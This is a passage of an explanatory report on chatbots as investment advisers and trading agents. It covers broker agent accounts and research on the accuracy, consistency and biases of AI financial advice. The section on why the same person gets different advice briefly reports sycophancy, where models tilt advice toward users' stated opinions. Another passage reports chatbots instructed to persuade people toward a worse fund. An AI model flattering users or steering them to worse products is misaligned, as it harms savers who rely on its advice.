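# Language models as investment advisers and trading agents: the risks of delegating money decisions to chatbots

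## What does it mean to hand a money decision to a chatbot?

A language model is software trained on large amounts of text to answer written requests. Most people use one as a chatbot, by typing questions into OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. Many of those questions concern money, such as how much to save, which fund to buy, or whether to sell a share that has fallen. In 2026 several American brokers also began to let customers connect a language model to a brokerage account and have it trade. A program called a trading agent repeatedly sends the model market data and turns its replies into buy and sell orders.

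Automated investing is older than chatbots. A robo-adviser asks each client a fixed set of questions about age, savings goals and attitude to losses, and preset rules turn the answers into a portfolio. Two clients who give the same answers get the same portfolio, and the firm can check the rules before anyone relies on them. A language model instead writes a new answer to each request based on its wording, and nobody has written down in advance what it will recommend to whom.

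### Five degrees of delegation

Delegation means letting a model's output settle a decision, whether a person or a program then carries it out. People can hand over more or less of the decision:

1. Asking for information. A saver asks a chatbot why a share rose that morning, and works out alone what to do about it.
2. Following a recommendation. The saver asks how to divide £10,000 between shares and bonds, then buys what the reply names.
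3. Approving a model's proposed trades. An agent fills in an order for $200 of Ford shares, and the customer taps to confirm.
4. Letting an agent trade alone. The customer tells the agent to buy a share whenever it drops, and the orders go out with no further confirmation.
5. Carrying out tasks a model assigns. A model that manages a small shop's budget tells a worker which goods to buy and what to pay, and the worker goes and buys them.

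The list is not ordered by danger. Someone who moves a whole pension on a chatbot's recommendation has more at stake than someone who lets an agent trade with $200. The categories also overlap. A saver who follows a recommendation still has to find the fund, choose the amount and look at the price. Each step is a chance to reconsider, and an order that arrives already filled in removes most of those chances. A single setting in an app may be all that separates approving trades from letting the agent trade alone.

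Regulators have started to study the same scale. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms in the UK, published a survey, conducted in April 2026, on how consumers' attitudes change as AI tools go "from supporting decisions to taking action on consumers' behalf".

### Risk, return and how to measure them

For most savers, the most important decision is their stock share, the percentage of their financial assets held in shares or share funds. Over long periods, shares have tended to earn more than savings accounts or government bonds, but their prices have swung far more. If shares fall by 40% and everything else keeps its value, a saver with £10,000 loses £2,400 with a stock share of 60% and £800 with a stock share of 20%. The better choice depends on when the saver needs the money and how much loss they can bear. Suitability is the legal requirement that a recommendation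 fit the client's goals, circumstances and willingness to take risk.

Finance usually measures risk by the standard deviation of returns, which shows how widely they scatter around their average. Diversification, spreading money over many assets, lowers it, but only up to a point. Suppose a portfolio holds n shares in equal amounts, each with standard deviation σ, and each pair with correlation ρ. The variance of the portfolio (its standard deviation squared) is then

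σ²/n + (1 − 1/n)ρσ²

As shares are added, σ²/n approaches zero, leaving ρσ², the part of the variance that comes from shares rising and falling together. With σ at 30% and ρ at 0.3, a single share has a standard deviation of 30% and a portfolio of twenty has about 17%, but adding more shares can't reduce it below about 16%. This remaining risk is market exposure, which every holder of a broad share fund bears. Ten technology companies diversify a portfolio less than their number suggests because their shares tend to move together. If their correlation is 0.7, a portfolio of all ten still has a standard deviation of about 26%.

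Leverage means investing with borrowed money. A customer who puts in $1,000 and borrows another $1,000 loses 20% of her own money when the investment falls by 10%, and all of it when the investment halves, before counting interest.

A drawdown is the fall of a portfolio from its highest value to a later low. An account that grows from $10,000 to $12,000 and then falls to $9,000 has a drawdown of 25%, although it is only 10% below its starting value. It needs a gain of 33% to return to its peak.

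To compare two strategies that take different amounts of risk, investors often use the Sharpe ratio:

(average return − risk-free rate) / standard deviation of returns

The risk-free rate is roughly what short-term government debt pays. If that is 3%, a cautious fund that earns 8% a year with a standard deviation of 15% has a Sharpe ratio of 0.33. A bolder fund that earns 12% with a standard deviation of 36% has a ratio of 0.25, so it earns more, but less for each unit of risk. An investor who doubles her stake in the cautious fund with money borrowed at 3% can expect 13% a year with a standard deviation of 30%, which is a higher return than the bolder fund's at lower risk. A reliable estimate of the ratio requires a long record, though. After three months of trading, an estimate of the yearly Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 2, which is several times the ratio of either fund.

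### Inside an agent account

The first wave of agentic trading products arrived between March and June 2026, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). The broker Public began rolling out its agents on 31 March. Robinhood, a brokerage app popular with small investors, followed on 27 May, the crypto exchange Coinbase on 11 June, and the finance company SoFi in late June, after buying Composer Securities. Robinhood's May version suited technical users because they had to bring their own agent. It launched as a test version for shares only (Robinhood, 2026), and options came soon afterwards.

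The chatbot communicates with the broker through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI agents to outside apps and services. The broker runs a server that publishes a list of tools, each with a name and a description. To use a tool, the model writes a short structured request that names it and fills in the details. The server executes the request, which allows a model that only produces text to move money. It then returns the result as text, which the model can use in its next reply.

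To set up agentic trading at Robinhood, according to the broker's *Agentic Trading overview*, a customer pastes the address of its MCP server into an AI platform such as Claude, ChatGPT or Grok, logs in on a desktop computer, and opens a separate brokerage account for the agent. The agent can place orders only in that account, but it can read balances, positions, transactions and account numbers across all of the customer's Robinhood accounts. The separate account therefore caps the money an agent can trade with, but does little to limit the information that reaches the company behind the model.

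Then comes the instruction, in plain English. One of Robinhood's examples tells the agent to buy $100 of an invented share, ROAR, "every time the price decreases 2% or more in 1 day". Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists the tools that an agent had for such a job in the first weeks, and they suggest how a run might go:

- The agent requests a quote, which contains the current price and the previous day's close. If ROAR closed at $50 and now trades at $48.90, it has fallen 2.2%, and the condition holds.
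- It requests a snapshot of the portfolio to see whether the account has $100 to spend.
- It checks whether the broker sells fractions of this share, since $100 buys 2.04 of them.
- It submits the order to a simulator, which returns any warnings.
- It places the order, and the customer's phone shows a notification.

Ten minutes later ROAR trades at $48.80, now 2.4% below the previous close, and the instruction doesn't specify whether the agent should buy again. The customer probably meant one purchase a day, but a new run of the model has no record of the earlier purchase unless the agent looks up the order history or its software keeps notes. Brokers have long offered conditional orders, in which the customer fills in a form and the rule has one meaning. With a plain-English instruction, the model has to choose an interpretation, so even a customer who believes she has fixed the rule herself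 has delegated part of it.

An instruction containing "every time" also needs something to start the model repeatedly, because a language model does nothing between requests. Technical users can schedule this with their own software. For everyone else, Robinhood has announced Loops, standing instructions that an agent repeats around the clock. For example, an agent could check the market each morning and trade if certain conditions hold. At the end of October 2026, Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*, still listed the feature as "coming soon".

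Loops are part of a simpler product that Robinhood (2026) presented at its customer event in Houston on 29 September. The agent is inside the app, so the customer has no server address to paste. The customer names the agent, opens the agent account, picks a model and types instructions, and must approve each trade unless they turn that setting off. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026), written for Fortune, describes a demonstration in which the choice was between OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Roberts wrote that all of the broker's roughly 29 million customers would have access from that week, but Robinhood's own announcement promised the agents "soon" to eligible customers in the United States. By 27 October its chief executive, Vlad Tenev, was telling investors that agent trading now worked inside the app, though this part was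 at an early stage, according to the Chinese transcript in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). Access therefore probably followed in the weeks after the September announcement.

### Thirty million trades a day?

Robinhood's September announcement included two widely repeated figures. Customers had opened more than 150,000 agent accounts, up from the 70,000 that The Information reported for early July, and agents were using the broker's tools almost 30 million times a day. The Fortune article described this tool use as agents "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day, which sounds like a count of trades.

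The 30 million figure counts tool uses, most of which are very unlikely to be trades. Of the ten tools on Robinhood's early list, seven only look something up, one simulates an order, one cancels an order, and one places an order. The ROAR purchase above took five tool uses for one trade, and on a day when the price held steady, the agent would keep requesting quotes and buy nothing. Thirty million uses a day across 150,000 accounts come to 200 per account. An agent that requests a price every two minutes through a 6.5-hour trading session makes 195 requests without buying a share. Abhishek Fatehpuria, who runs brokerage products at Robinhood, told The Information in July that some customers seemed to use their agent accounts mainly for research. The number of orders the agents place can't be calculated from the 30 million figure.

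Tenev put the assets in agent accounts at more than $250 million in late October, 金融界 reports, out of almost $400 billion on the whole platform. That is about 0.06% of the assets, while the number of agent accounts equals about half a percent of the customer base. Robinhood's automated investing service, which manages portfolios for a percentage fee like a robo-adviser, had already drawn $1.6 billion from more than 285,000 customers by April. Divided by the September count of agent accounts, $250 million comes to roughly $1,700 each. The average for funded accounts must be higher, since some customers will have opened an account and left it empty, but these are still small sums. They fit The Information's description of customers who are mostly experimenting, sometimes by setting one agent against another.

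Running costs take a larger share of a small account. Robinhood sells data feeds for its in-app agents at $5 to $30 a month. A $10 monthly subscription costs $120 a year, or 7% of a $1,700 account. A 7% return would be a decent year for a broad share fund, and the agent has to earn that much just to cover the subscription, not counting what the customer pays to run the model.

### Chatbots that can see the bank account

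The developers of the models have also moved into personal finance, with tighter limits. On 15 May 2026, OpenAI gave American subscribers to its Pro plan a preview of a feature that lets them link ChatGPT to accounts at any of more than 12,000 financial institutions (Quartz, 2026). ChatGPT can show and discuss their spending, bills, subscriptions and portfolio performance, but it cannot move money. Subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan got the feature on 30 June (Hall, *OpenAI's personal finance features for ChatGPT expands to more customers*, 2026). On 5 November, Anthropic announced a similar beta for paying American subscribers, which is also read-only and excludes investment holdings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Opens Claude Personal Finance Beta to U.S. Subscribers*, 2026).

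These features go only as far as recommendations on the scale of delegation. They make the recommendations more personal, because the model no longer depends on what the user remembers to mention about debts or income. The read-only limit applies only to these features. Robinhood lists both ChatGPT and Claude among the platforms that customers can connect to an agent account, so a subscriber who lets ChatGPT view her bank balance through one feature can also have it buy shares through another.

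### How common is it to ask?

Far more people ask a chatbot about money than let one trade. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* gives the most detailed recent figures for young investors. On 24 July 2026, the regulator surveyed 666 people in the UK aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying some within a year. Four in five had used AI for help with investing, and around two-thirds did so occasionally or regularly. 56% said they trusted AI tools, compared with 47% for television and radio, 46% for the press and 29% for social media influencers. Two-thirds expected to rely on AI more over the coming year.

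These numbers come from young people who are interested in investing and answer surveys on an online platform, a group that probably uses chatbots more than the public does. The FCA calls them "less experienced" investors, but the only entry conditions it lists are age and an interest in investments. It paraphrases the survey questions in its release, and "help with investing" could mean asking what a bond is or buying whatever the chatbot names. The numbers are therefore weak evidence of how many people delegate decisions to a chatbot.

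Another British survey found lower use in a wider group. City AM's *Brits increasingly turning to ChatGPT for investment advice* reported in January 2026 on a survey of 1,000 adults by the research company STRAT7. In the past year, 55% had used AI platforms for financial guidance, while 81% had used banks' websites. "Financial guidance" includes budgeting and mortgages as well as the investment advice in the headline, so at most 55% of these adults had asked AI about investing.

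In the FCA's survey, 38% of respondents thought it fine to make an investment decision based solely on the output of AI. Yet 73% knew that AI can give inaccurate information, and 86% understood that they needed to check the sources it refers to. At least 24% must therefore have accepted the need to check while also thinking it fine to rely on AI alone. The survey also found that 44% believed AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32% expected compensation from the UK's official schemes if the advice went wrong. The FCA says both beliefs are mistaken for general-purpose chatbots.

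## How good is chatbots' advice on saving and investing?

A chatbot can quote the wrong tax allowance in an otherwise sensible savings plan, or get every fact right and still recommend a portfolio far too risky for a retired couple. Researchers have therefore judged the advice in three ways. Some check its facts, some compare it with what financial theory recommends for someone of the user's age and income, and others compare it with what people do without a chatbot or what a human adviser would tell them.

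### Tax, allowances and products

In September 2025 the British consumer group Which? asked six AI tools 40 common questions, and its experts scored the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. Perplexity came first with 71 out of 100, ChatGPT second to last with 64, and Meta AI last with 55. Many of the questions concerned law, health or travel, so the totals are a poor guide to the quality of the tools' financial advice.

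One question contained a deliberate mistake: "How should I invest my £25k annual ISA allowance?" The yearly allowance for an ISA (Individual Savings Account), which shelters savings and investments from UK tax, was £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot both accepted the false figure and gave advice that could have led a saver to break the rules. A chatbot that doesn't correct such mistakes fails the people who most need help, because they often have these facts wrong.

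A newer test by Which?, from 2026, covered only personal finance. Its journalists asked the free versions of five tools 15 questions on subjects such as pensions, mortgages and tax. Average marks for accuracy ran from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Google's Gemini. (These are marks for quality, so 58% doesn't mean that 42% of the answers were wrong.) The tools did well on questions with stable answers that are easy to find online, such as how equity release, a way for older owners to draw money from their homes, works. Many of the errors involved facts that change:

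- ChatGPT named a savings product that does not exist, and Copilot quoted inaccurate savings rates.
- Copilot and Google's AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that stopped applying in October 2024.
- ChatGPT sent a user with a lost pension to an advisory service that had closed.
- Several tools gave American information when the question did not mention the UK.

Google objected that 15 questions are too few to be representative. OpenAI replied that its own tests, with web search turned on, produced different results. Both points are fair, and Which? names the products it tested but not the models behind them. Still, many savers use a free chatbot on its ordinary settings.

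Outdated data can also lead to bad share recommendations. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity with three styles of prompt. It found outdated data, misunderstood financial concepts, and errors that carried over from one step of the reasoning to the next.

A saver can check a tax rate on a government website in a minute, but checking whether 60% of a portfolio should be in stocks is much harder. A poor choice of stock allocation can also cost far more over a working life than a mistake about a tax rate.

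### What the theory recommends

Life cycle theory is the standard account in economics of how people should save and invest. Pay rises, stops at retirement and sometimes collapses, but most people would rather spend similar amounts from year to year. They should therefore save while they earn, keep a buffer for a job loss, and run their savings down in old age. In the usual mathematical version, a person chooses how much to spend and how to invest each year so as to maximise the expected value of

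Σ βᵗ · cₜ^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

Here cₜ is spending in year t. The discount factor β measures patience. When β is 0.96, well-being next year counts 4% less than well-being now. The number γ measures aversion to risk.

The theory also explains why the share of savings held in stocks should fall with age. Future wages are a form of wealth, and for many workers a fairly safe one. Suppose two workers each want 30% of their total wealth, including future wages, in stocks. A 30-year-old with $20,000 saved and future wages worth $800,000 today would want $246,000 in stocks, which is more than she has saved, so she should put all her savings into them. A 60-year-old with $500,000 saved and future wages worth $200,000 today would want $210,000 in stocks, which is 42% of his savings.

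### A simulated lifetime of following GPT-5.2

*AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) measured chatbot advice against this theory. Most earlier tests used prompts written by researchers, but Choukhmane and colleagues asked 1,000 American adults to write their own, and kept 952 after removing answers that were vague or written by AI. Each person described their finances, then asked how much to spend over the coming year and how to divide their investments between stocks and safer options. The descriptions averaged 43 words and the requests 27 words each. Only about a third of the descriptions included a dollar amount.

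The researchers then simulated 1,000 people from age 22 until death, with realistic pay, job losses and investment returns. In one simulated year, a worker aged 26 earns $68,810 ($62,223 after tax) and has $24,380 saved. The program picks a message by a real respondent in similar circumstances and swaps in the simulated worker's figures. This respondent wanted to go out more without sacrificing savings. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recommends building an emergency fund, regularly investing perhaps 15–25% of gross pay, and putting $300 to $600 a month into a separate "fun" account. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, converts this reply into $44,378 to spend, $12,445 for stock funds and $5,400 for bonds and savings accounts. The program draws the year's returns and changes in pay, the worker turns 27, and the process repeats with another respondent's message.

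GPT-5 Mini's translation of the advice into dollar amounts is rough. The $12,445 is 20% of after-tax pay, although the advice referred to pre-tax pay. The $5,400 equals twelve months at $450, the middle of the range for the fun account, so the model seems to have counted spending money as savings. These errors probably don't drive the results, because spending and the share invested in stocks followed much the same paths over a lifetime when Choukhmane and colleagues had GPT-5.2 supply the amounts itself.

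GPT-5.2 did well on the broad principles. Nearly all the simulated people came to own stock funds, while a third of the survey respondents owned no shares. The simulated people's stock share averaged about 65% and declined after roughly age 45; the respondents' average was around 30%. Virtually all the simulated people had more than $10,000 in financial wealth by age 30, while more than 20% of respondents in every age group had less than that. Very little of the simulated money went into individual shares, crypto or gold.

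Much of the improvement, however, comes from following the advice every year for decades. When the researchers applied a single round of advice to the respondents' actual finances, the proportion owning stocks rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points and the average stock share by about 5. The simulation also assumes that people follow the advice exactly, and it leaves out decisions about housing, insurance and managing debt.

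### Where the advice departs from the theory

GPT-5.2 relied heavily on rules of thumb. Of the saving rates it recommended, 31% were multiples of 10%. In retirement, more than 98% of the recommended withdrawals were at or below 4% of savings, in line with a rule popular among financial advisers since the 1990s. According to the theory, retired people should spend their savings faster. To make the theory fit GPT-5.2's advice, Choukhmane and colleagues needed a β of 1.034, which describes someone who cares more about next year than about this one. With that β, well-being at 65 counts nearly four times as much as at 25. They also suggest that a high savings target may be sensible for people who usually fall short of their targets.

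The advice after a job loss is harder to defend. In the simulations, losing a job cut income by roughly half, and recommended spending fell by a similar percentage, even for people with ample savings. Under the theory, these people's spending should barely fall, because their savings make up for the lost income. GPT-5.2 mentioned accessible savings in 84% of its replies but rarely advised people who had lost their jobs to use them fully.

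GPT-5.2 also failed to rebalance. If a saver has $60,000 in stocks and $40,000 in bonds, and the stocks gain 50%, they rise from 60% to 69% of her portfolio. She would have to sell some to get back to 60%. GPT-5.2 tended to recommend where to put new savings and to leave existing holdings alone, so the percentage held in stocks changed almost as much as returns alone would have changed it. Real households' portfolios also drift, but by about half as much.

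Some of these faults come from the prompts. The researchers wrote a more structured prompt that set out each person's finances, stated assumptions about returns and taxes, and told the model to act as a professional adviser. With this prompt, the implied β fell to 0.99, spending held up better after a job loss, and round numbers became less common, but the model still failed to rebalance. But "regular people are not writing their prompts the way a finance professor is," Choukhmane told MIT Sloan, the business school where he teaches.

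The researchers repeated the main analysis with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Terra and got similar results, with the same round numbers, spending cuts and drift. They ran GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting to approximate what most ChatGPT users get. A model with more time to reason might do better, but they did not test that.

### Who writes the prompt

Choukhmane and colleagues reran the simulation with prompts from one group at a time to see whether some groups get better advice. Pay, job losses and returns were the same in every run, so the gaps in wealth at age 60 come from differences in the prompts and replies.

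| Prompts written by | Wealth at 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | $60,000 (4.1%) lower | Average stock share 2.9 points lower |
| People with lower financial literacy, compared with higher | $46,000 (4.1%) lower | Average stock share 1.6 points lower |
| People who had not used AI for financial advice, compared with those who had | $100,000 (5.7%) lower | Savings 4.3% lower |

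The gender gap could have two causes. Men and women may ask for different things, or the model may treat them differently when they ask for the same thing. To separate the two, the researchers took the 83% of prompts that gave no clue to the writer's gender and added either "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. They then estimated

change in stock-fund share = D × (a woman wrote the prompt) + S × (the label reads "I am a woman") + an effect for age, income and employment group

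Because the labels are random, S measures how the model responds to gender when the rest of the message is the same, and D measures the effect of what women and men write. D was −0.96 percentage points and S was −0.54, each with a standard error of 0.15. A prompt written by a woman and labelled as a woman's therefore lowered the recommended stock-fund share by 1.5 points. About two thirds of that came from what people wrote and one third from the model's response to the label. This split describes a single year's advice, so it can't be applied directly to the $60,000.

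Men wrote more about stocks and investment strategies, and women more about debt and safe products such as certificates of deposit. Advice should respond to such differences, at least where they reflect what the person needs. The label effect is harder to justify. GPT-5.2 may have used gender to estimate how much risk someone wants to take, but gender is a crude guide, and the model could have replied with a question about risk instead. Similar labels for race had almost no effect on the recommended stock-fund share.

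### Ask for shares, and get Nvidia

The simulated savers held nearly all their risky investments in diversified stock funds. Other studies have found that chatbots recommend narrow portfolios of famous companies. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers asked their questions.

In a 2025 paper, *Biased echoes*, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann asked earlier chatbots how to invest $10,000. They sent 270 prompts to ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5), Gemini and Copilot, varying the investor's age and appetite for risk. The suggested portfolios had more than 93% of their shares in American companies, compared with 59% in a fund that tracks the world market. Over half the money went into single shares or funds whose managers pick investments. The researchers had asked for a table with names and ticker symbols, which probably pushed the replies towards individual securities. In a later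 check, portfolios from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same biases and were even more concentrated in particular industries.

ChatGPT's advice improved when the prompt included an extra sentence telling it to avoid common mistakes such as poor diversification. The American portion fell to about 80%, and the portion in the most heavily traded shares fell to roughly the world fund's level.

In *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) followed newer models: ChatGPT 5.0 and 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. They collected recommendations daily from August 2025 and tracked how the shares performed afterwards, so the models could not have known the outcome. ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks, research finds* (2026) reports that a version of ChatGPT chose roughly 20 holdings and kept 18% to 20% of the money in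 the chipmaker Nvidia. Chipmakers made up 40.9% of the models' portfolios on average, according to Altiorem's summary of the study, *AI managed household portfolios*. When left to choose freely, the models picked shares that together tended to move 1.6% for every 1% move in the market.

Over six months these portfolios beat the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, by 1.7 percentage points. When Carlin and colleagues compared each share with those of companies similar in size, valuation and recent performance, the advantage shrank to 0.6 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The models had bought a type of share that was doing well, but they found no sign that the models could pick the best companies within that type.

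Carlin and colleagues attribute the choices mainly to media attention. The chosen companies appeared in nearly ten times as many news articles as the average firm, but this is weak evidence by itself because large companies get more coverage and any fund that weights companies by size holds mostly large ones. The researchers' statistical analysis of the holdings supports the link more directly. CFA Institute (2026), the professional body for investment analysts, describes a plausible mechanism. A model's training data contains little about a small industrial firm with improving profits, so the model describes the firm cautiously, while it describes a famous technology company optimistically even when the shares have become expensive.

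*Your AI, Not Your View* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also found a preference for large companies, but most of the models tested favoured contrarian strategies, which go against recent price trends. Carlin and colleagues instead found a tilt towards shares that had recently risen. The evidence that chatbots favour large companies is therefore stronger than the evidence that they favour shares that have recently risen.

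An ordinary saver who asks a chatbot for winning shares will probably get a concentrated bet on well-known companies, while one who asks how to save for retirement will probably get index funds. Carlin and colleagues asked for shares that would beat an index over a year, a request that an index fund can't satisfy. Choukhmane and colleagues had people ask about dividing savings between stocks and safer options, which invites a reply about funds. Neither study shows how often real users ask each kind of question.

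### The alternative is often no adviser

How chatbots compare with human advisers depends largely on the advisers' fees. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) describes a study in which 190 professional advisers and nine language models chose one of seven ready-made portfolios, from cautious to adventurous, for each of the same ten fictional wealthy clients. Most models chose safer portfolios than the advisers did and adjusted less to the client's circumstances. Some newer models took more risk than the advisers, and one version of GPT-5.2 closely matched the overall spread of the advisers' choices.

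The most cautious model's advice produced the worst of the AI results. It would have turned £100,000 into an estimated £189,100 over 20 years (about 3.2% a year), compared with £230,700 (about 4.3% a year) for the average human recommendation. A typical adviser's fee of 1% a year would cut the human result to £190,300, removing nearly all of the gap.

The human advisers' average is not a correct answer either. *Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025), the working-paper version of the study, found that advisers who held more shares themselves tended to have clients who held more shares. The advisers worked in private banking, and over a third of their clients had more than $30 million. How much money a cautious portfolio gives up also depends on what the researchers assumed about future returns. In their figures, a portfolio one step safer returns about one percentage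 point less a year and is hardly any steadier over ten years. If shares do worse than the researchers assumed, the cautious models' advice will look better.

Baeckström and Matkovskyy cite surveys in which only 10% of adults in the UK and 27% in the United States used a financial adviser. For everyone else, a chatbot's advice is better compared with what the respondents in the American survey were already doing, and a third of them owned no shares.

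Human advisers can also give bad advice that benefits themselves. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reviews evidence that insurance agents on commission recommended products that were worse for the customer in every outcome than an available alternative. Some advisers recommend expensive funds sincerely and buy the same funds for themselves. A general-purpose chatbot has an advantage over an adviser on commission, because it earns nothing from the index fund it recommends.

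That advantage depends on who runs the chatbot and what they tell it to do. Greubel and colleagues asked people to choose between two funds that tracked the same index, one of which was certain to leave them with more money. A chatbot told to promote the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by 23.6 percentage points, and one told to promote the worse fund lowered that share by 29.3 points. Commercial links have already appeared in ordinary answers. In the 2025 Which? test, ChatGPT and Perplexity answered a question about tax refunds with links to high-fee companies alongside the free government service.

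## Why can the same person get different advice?

A saver asks a chatbot how much of her money should be in stocks, and asks again two years later. Her income and savings have hardly changed, but the recommended share has risen from 40% to 70%. Several things could explain this. Models base much of a portfolio on how much risk the client says she will take, and people answer that question differently from one occasion to the next. A model's replies are also partly random, so the same request can produce a different number. And the model may have adjusted its advice to fit an opinion she mentioned in passing, because models tend to agree with their users, which is known as sycophancy.

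The advice a person gets varies widely only when the model relies heavily on one of their answers and they don't always answer that question the same way.

### One answer decides most of the portfolio

In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) measured how much of a client's profile a model uses. They invented 1,000 clients whose age, income, savings, debts, family and risk tolerance varied almost independently. Four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano) then divided each client's money among 20 products, from savings accounts to cryptocurrency.

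A model can mention a client's debts in its explanation and still ignore them in the portfolio, so Ross and Lo worked from the recommended percentages. For each type of asset, they fitted a simple statistical model that predicts the percentage from the client's characteristics. The fitted model shows how much each characteristic contributes to the prediction. Ross and Lo scaled these contributions to add up to 1 and called the sum of their squares the feature concentration:

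FC = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

If three characteristics have importance shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, FC is 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66. Equal shares give 0.33, the lowest value possible with three characteristics. If one characteristic had a share of 1, FC would be 1.

GPT-4o's stock allocations had an FC of 0.78, and the simple model accounted for 88% of the variation in them. Risk tolerance had an importance share of 0.88, and the square of that share is nearly the whole FC. Ross and Lo use the term "heuristic collapse" for reducing a decision with many relevant factors to a rule of thumb about one or two. Here, the rule is that aggressive clients get stocks and conservative clients get bonds.

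Ross and Lo report that risk tolerance had 57–88% of the weight in most of the models' decisions, and describe GPT-5.4 as spreading its weight more evenly. Their detailed figures for stocks differ slightly: 88% for GPT-4o, 69% for Nano, 55% for GPT-5.4 and 54% for Mini. GPT-5.4 stands out more in its cash allocations, where the client's liquid assets mattered most, with 30% of the weight. For GPT-4o, risk tolerance had 82% of the weight in that decision.

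Web search helped in some cases. With search, the weight of risk tolerance in GPT-4o's cash allocations fell from 82% to 42%. For stocks it fell only from 88% to 81%, and in GPT-5.4 Mini it rose from 54% to 63%. Search also made different clients' portfolios more alike in three of the four models, possibly because the models found the same current products each time. The models rarely chose to search, doing so for none of the clients when search was merely available and for 0.7% when the prompt encouraged it.

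People could disagree about whether this reliance is a fault. In the standard formula of portfolio theory, someone half as averse to risk should hold twice as large a share of her wealth in stocks, so attitude to risk should strongly affect the advice. Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues collected portfolios from 32 models for 64 investor profiles in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, and concluded that models can generally give suitable advice that takes important investor characteristics into account.

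Ross and Lo reply that willingness to take risk is different from the capacity to bear a loss. A 63-year-old who calls himself aggressive but needs his savings in two years has the willingness but not the capacity, and suitability rules require an adviser to consider both. Their concentration figures can't settle the dispute, because nobody knows the correct weight for risk tolerance, and the weights depend partly on how widely the invented clients differ. But it is hard to defend a portfolio that depends so much less on when the client needs the money than on how she describes her attitude to risk. *One Advisor for the Whole World?*, a working paper from the Leibniz Institute for Financial Research SAFE, also found that the leading models it tested failed to take account of a household's balance sheet even when the prompt stated it.

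### People change their answers

In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) examined how consistently people answer the crucial question of how much financial risk they are willing to take. The US Survey of Consumer Finances asked the same households this question in 2007 and 2009, with four possible answers from "substantial" risk to none. In 3,712 households the same person answered both times, and 41% of these people chose a different answer the second time.

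The financial crisis of 2008 came between the interviews, so some people's attitudes may have changed. But the average answer barely moved, so there was no general shift towards caution. A laboratory study in Switzerland and Germany also suggests that some of the variation is random. Participants rated their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10, and 171 of them did so again six months later, with no crisis in between. Of those, 36% changed their rating by two points or more. Mood, the framing of the question or a news story read that morning can all affect the answer.

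### The same households, with one answer changed

To test how these changes affect advice, Bakshi and colleagues drew 800 households from the American survey and wrote two prompts for each. Both prompts gave the household's age, education, income, net worth and financial assets as of 2007, followed by the risk question. They differed only in the answer to that question, which came from 2007 in one and 2009 in the other. In October 2026, seven models recommended what share to hold in stocks.

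For households that had changed their answer, the recommendation moved by an average of 24 to 35 percentage points. The researchers also sent the same prompt twice for each of the first 200 households to see how much the advice varies by chance.

| Model | Average change when the risk answer changed (points) | Average change when the same prompt was repeated (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
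| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

One prompt describes a 46-year-old with $37,000 in financial assets. For her, a shift of 24 to 35 percentage points would move about $9,000 to $13,000 into or out of stocks. The average shift across all 800 households, including the majority that received the same answer twice, was 10 to 16 points.

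A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next piece of text and then drawing one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws an unlikely piece, and at zero it should always take the most probable one. Bakshi and colleagues repeated part of the test at temperature zero, and changing the answer had about the same effect, so chance explains little of the variation in this test. But their prompts asked for a single number. Chance can matter more in a long conversation, because an early difference in one reply can change what the user asks next.

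The models' advice closely followed the risk answer. In a further test, the researchers described 100 households eleven times each, once with every rating from 0 to 10. The average recommended stock share was 48 to 72 percentage points higher at a rating of 10 than at 0, depending on the model. At 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any of the households, whatever their age or wealth. Among real American households with the same characteristics, the stock share ranges only from 26% to 37% across the whole scale. The contrast is large, although real portfolios are a poor standard because many people leave their money where it is.

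Younger clients got the least consistent advice. Recommendations moved by 20 points on average for households under 40, compared with 10 points for those 60 and over. Younger people changed their answers more often, and the models reacted more strongly to those changes. For older clients, the models capped the stock share even at the highest risk ratings, which left less room for it to move.

### How far should the advice move?

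Advice should respond to the risk answer to some extent, because the answer contains real information. Bakshi and colleagues used classical test theory, a standard approach to measurement error in psychology, to estimate how much. It treats the answer x as the sum of the person's true attitude t and random noise e:

x = t + e

Two numbers then matter. The reliability ρ is the share of the variation in answers that comes from true differences in attitude. The correlation between the 2007 and 2009 answers puts it at 0.47. R² is the share of the variation that the other facts in the profile (age, income, wealth and education) can predict, and it is 0.21. The weight that an adviser should give to the unpredicted part of an answer is

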